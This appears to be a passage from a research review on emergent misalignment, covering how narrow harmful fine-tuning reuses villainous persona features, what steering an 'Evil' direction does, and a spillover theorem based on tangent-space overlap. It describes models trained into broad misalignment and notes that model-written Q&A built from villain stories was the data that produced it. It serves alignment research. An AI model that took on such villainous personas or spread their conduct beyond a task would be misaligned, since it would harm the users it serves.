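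The researchers searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the effective features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same material did.

Exposure to villains is therefore not enough. Training on stories may teach a model to write about a villain, while training on questions and answers teaches it to reply as one. That would be a form of reassociation, because training would link an existing character to the assistant's turn. The model-written phrasing could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

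Persona directions can also help predict the spread. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), earlier researchers used them to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular trait. A direction that exists before fine-tuning would be unlikely to help identify such data if fine-tuning built an unrelated mechanism.

### A stable map of personality

Aneja, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, examined how models represent many personality traits, including those in standard psychological profiles such as the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and others such as sycophancy. The arrangement of these traits in activation space changed very little when harmful fine-tuning corrupted aligned models.

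Aneja and colleagues also altered directions that separate good conduct from bad. Removing such a direction raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying it kept misalignment below 3%. Directions taken from the model before harmful fine-tuning worked in the corrupted versions without adjustment. They conclude that harmful fine-tuning does not overwrite the model's representation of personality.

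Vetter and colleagues made models worse by adding villainous features, yet removing a direction named "Evil" also makes a model worse. A model may need to represent the difference between good and evil to avoid acting badly. If so, erasing the whole direction would remove that ability. Whether or not that is right, the stable arrangement of the traits is good evidence that the old representations survive. It is weaker evidence that nothing new appears alongside them, since a new component could make the model misaligned without moving the traits relative to one another.

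### When spillover is unavoidable

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that explains how a narrow change can spread even when the weights barely move. The theorem uses the matrix $J_x$, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each weight on the model's output for input $x$. The rows of these matrices for the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions in weight space called the tangent space. Early in training, gradient descent moves the weights only within this space.

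Let $D$ be a set of other inputs, on which nobody intends to change the model's behaviour. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest typical effect on those inputs of moving the weights one unit within the tangent space:

$$\gamma^2=\min_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim D}\,\lVert J_xv\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ runs over directions in the tangent space. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before fine-tuning and $\hat\theta$ the weights after it, then

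$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\lVert f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $r_0$ is the initial error on the fine-tuning examples, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest effect that one unit of movement can have on their outputs, and $c$ is a constant. To correct the error, the weights must move by at least about $\lVert r_0\rVert/\sigma_{\max}$. Each unit of that movement changes the outputs on $D$ by at least about $\gamma$.

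Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and fine-tuning has to raise its output by 1 on the input (0.6, 0.8). Gradient descent changes the weights by (0.6, 0.8), which also raises the output on the unrelated input (1, 0) by 0.6. No smaller change would fit the example, so a penalty on the size of the change can reduce this spillover only by leaving the example partly unlearned. Changing the weights by (0, 1.25) would fit the example without affecting the output on (1, 0), although it is a larger change. Avoiding spillover therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

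The proof assumes that gradient descent minimises squared error and fits the examples exactly. There must be far fewer outputs to fit than weights, and the examples must have independent effects on the weights. Training must also stay in the lazy regime, where a linear approximation of the model remains accurate. This requires the initial error to be small enough and the matrices $J_x$ to change slowly enough.

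Language model fine-tuning doesn't clearly meet these conditions. It normally maximises the log-probability of the right tokens instead of minimising squared error. Llama 3.1 8B also scores each of about 128,000 possible next tokens, so if every score counts as an output, 5,400 examples of a dozen tokens each have more outputs than the model has weights. Because $\gamma$ is a minimum over the whole tangent space, the bound gets weaker as the number of examples grows.

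Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on linear models and small networks, including one with a single attention layer. Spillover followed the overlap and persisted despite a penalty on weight changes. The researchers say confirming the explanation for real language models will take more detailed experiments.

Even with these limits, the theorem shows that broad changes don't require new features, since features stay nearly fixed in the lazy regime. It doesn't explain why the changes are harmful, because the bound applies equally to the copies that Vetter and colleagues trained on good advice, which stayed aligned. Persona features could explain the harm if bad advice pushes the weights in directions that strengthen a villainous character.

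### Does broad spread favour reuse?

Reuse better explains the content of the new behaviour. A few thousand examples of bad medical advice contain nothing about ruling the world, so if a model trained on them starts producing text about ruling the world, that content must come from earlier training.

How the harmful character takes over is less certain. Fine-tuning could strengthen a weak existing link between the assistant's turn and that character, which would be reweighting. It could also add a small new component that activates the character in every conversation, which would be reshaping. In either case, the harmful behavior would spread broadly through persona features the model already had.

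The clearest evidence against reuse would be a direction that causes broad misalignment in the fine-tuned model but affects the original model no more than a random direction does. Erasing the persona directions found in the original model would then leave most of the misalignment in place. Researchers could also pretrain a model without stories about villains or other harmful characters, then give it the same narrow fine-tuning. If it became misaligned just as broadly, existing personas could not be the main explanation.
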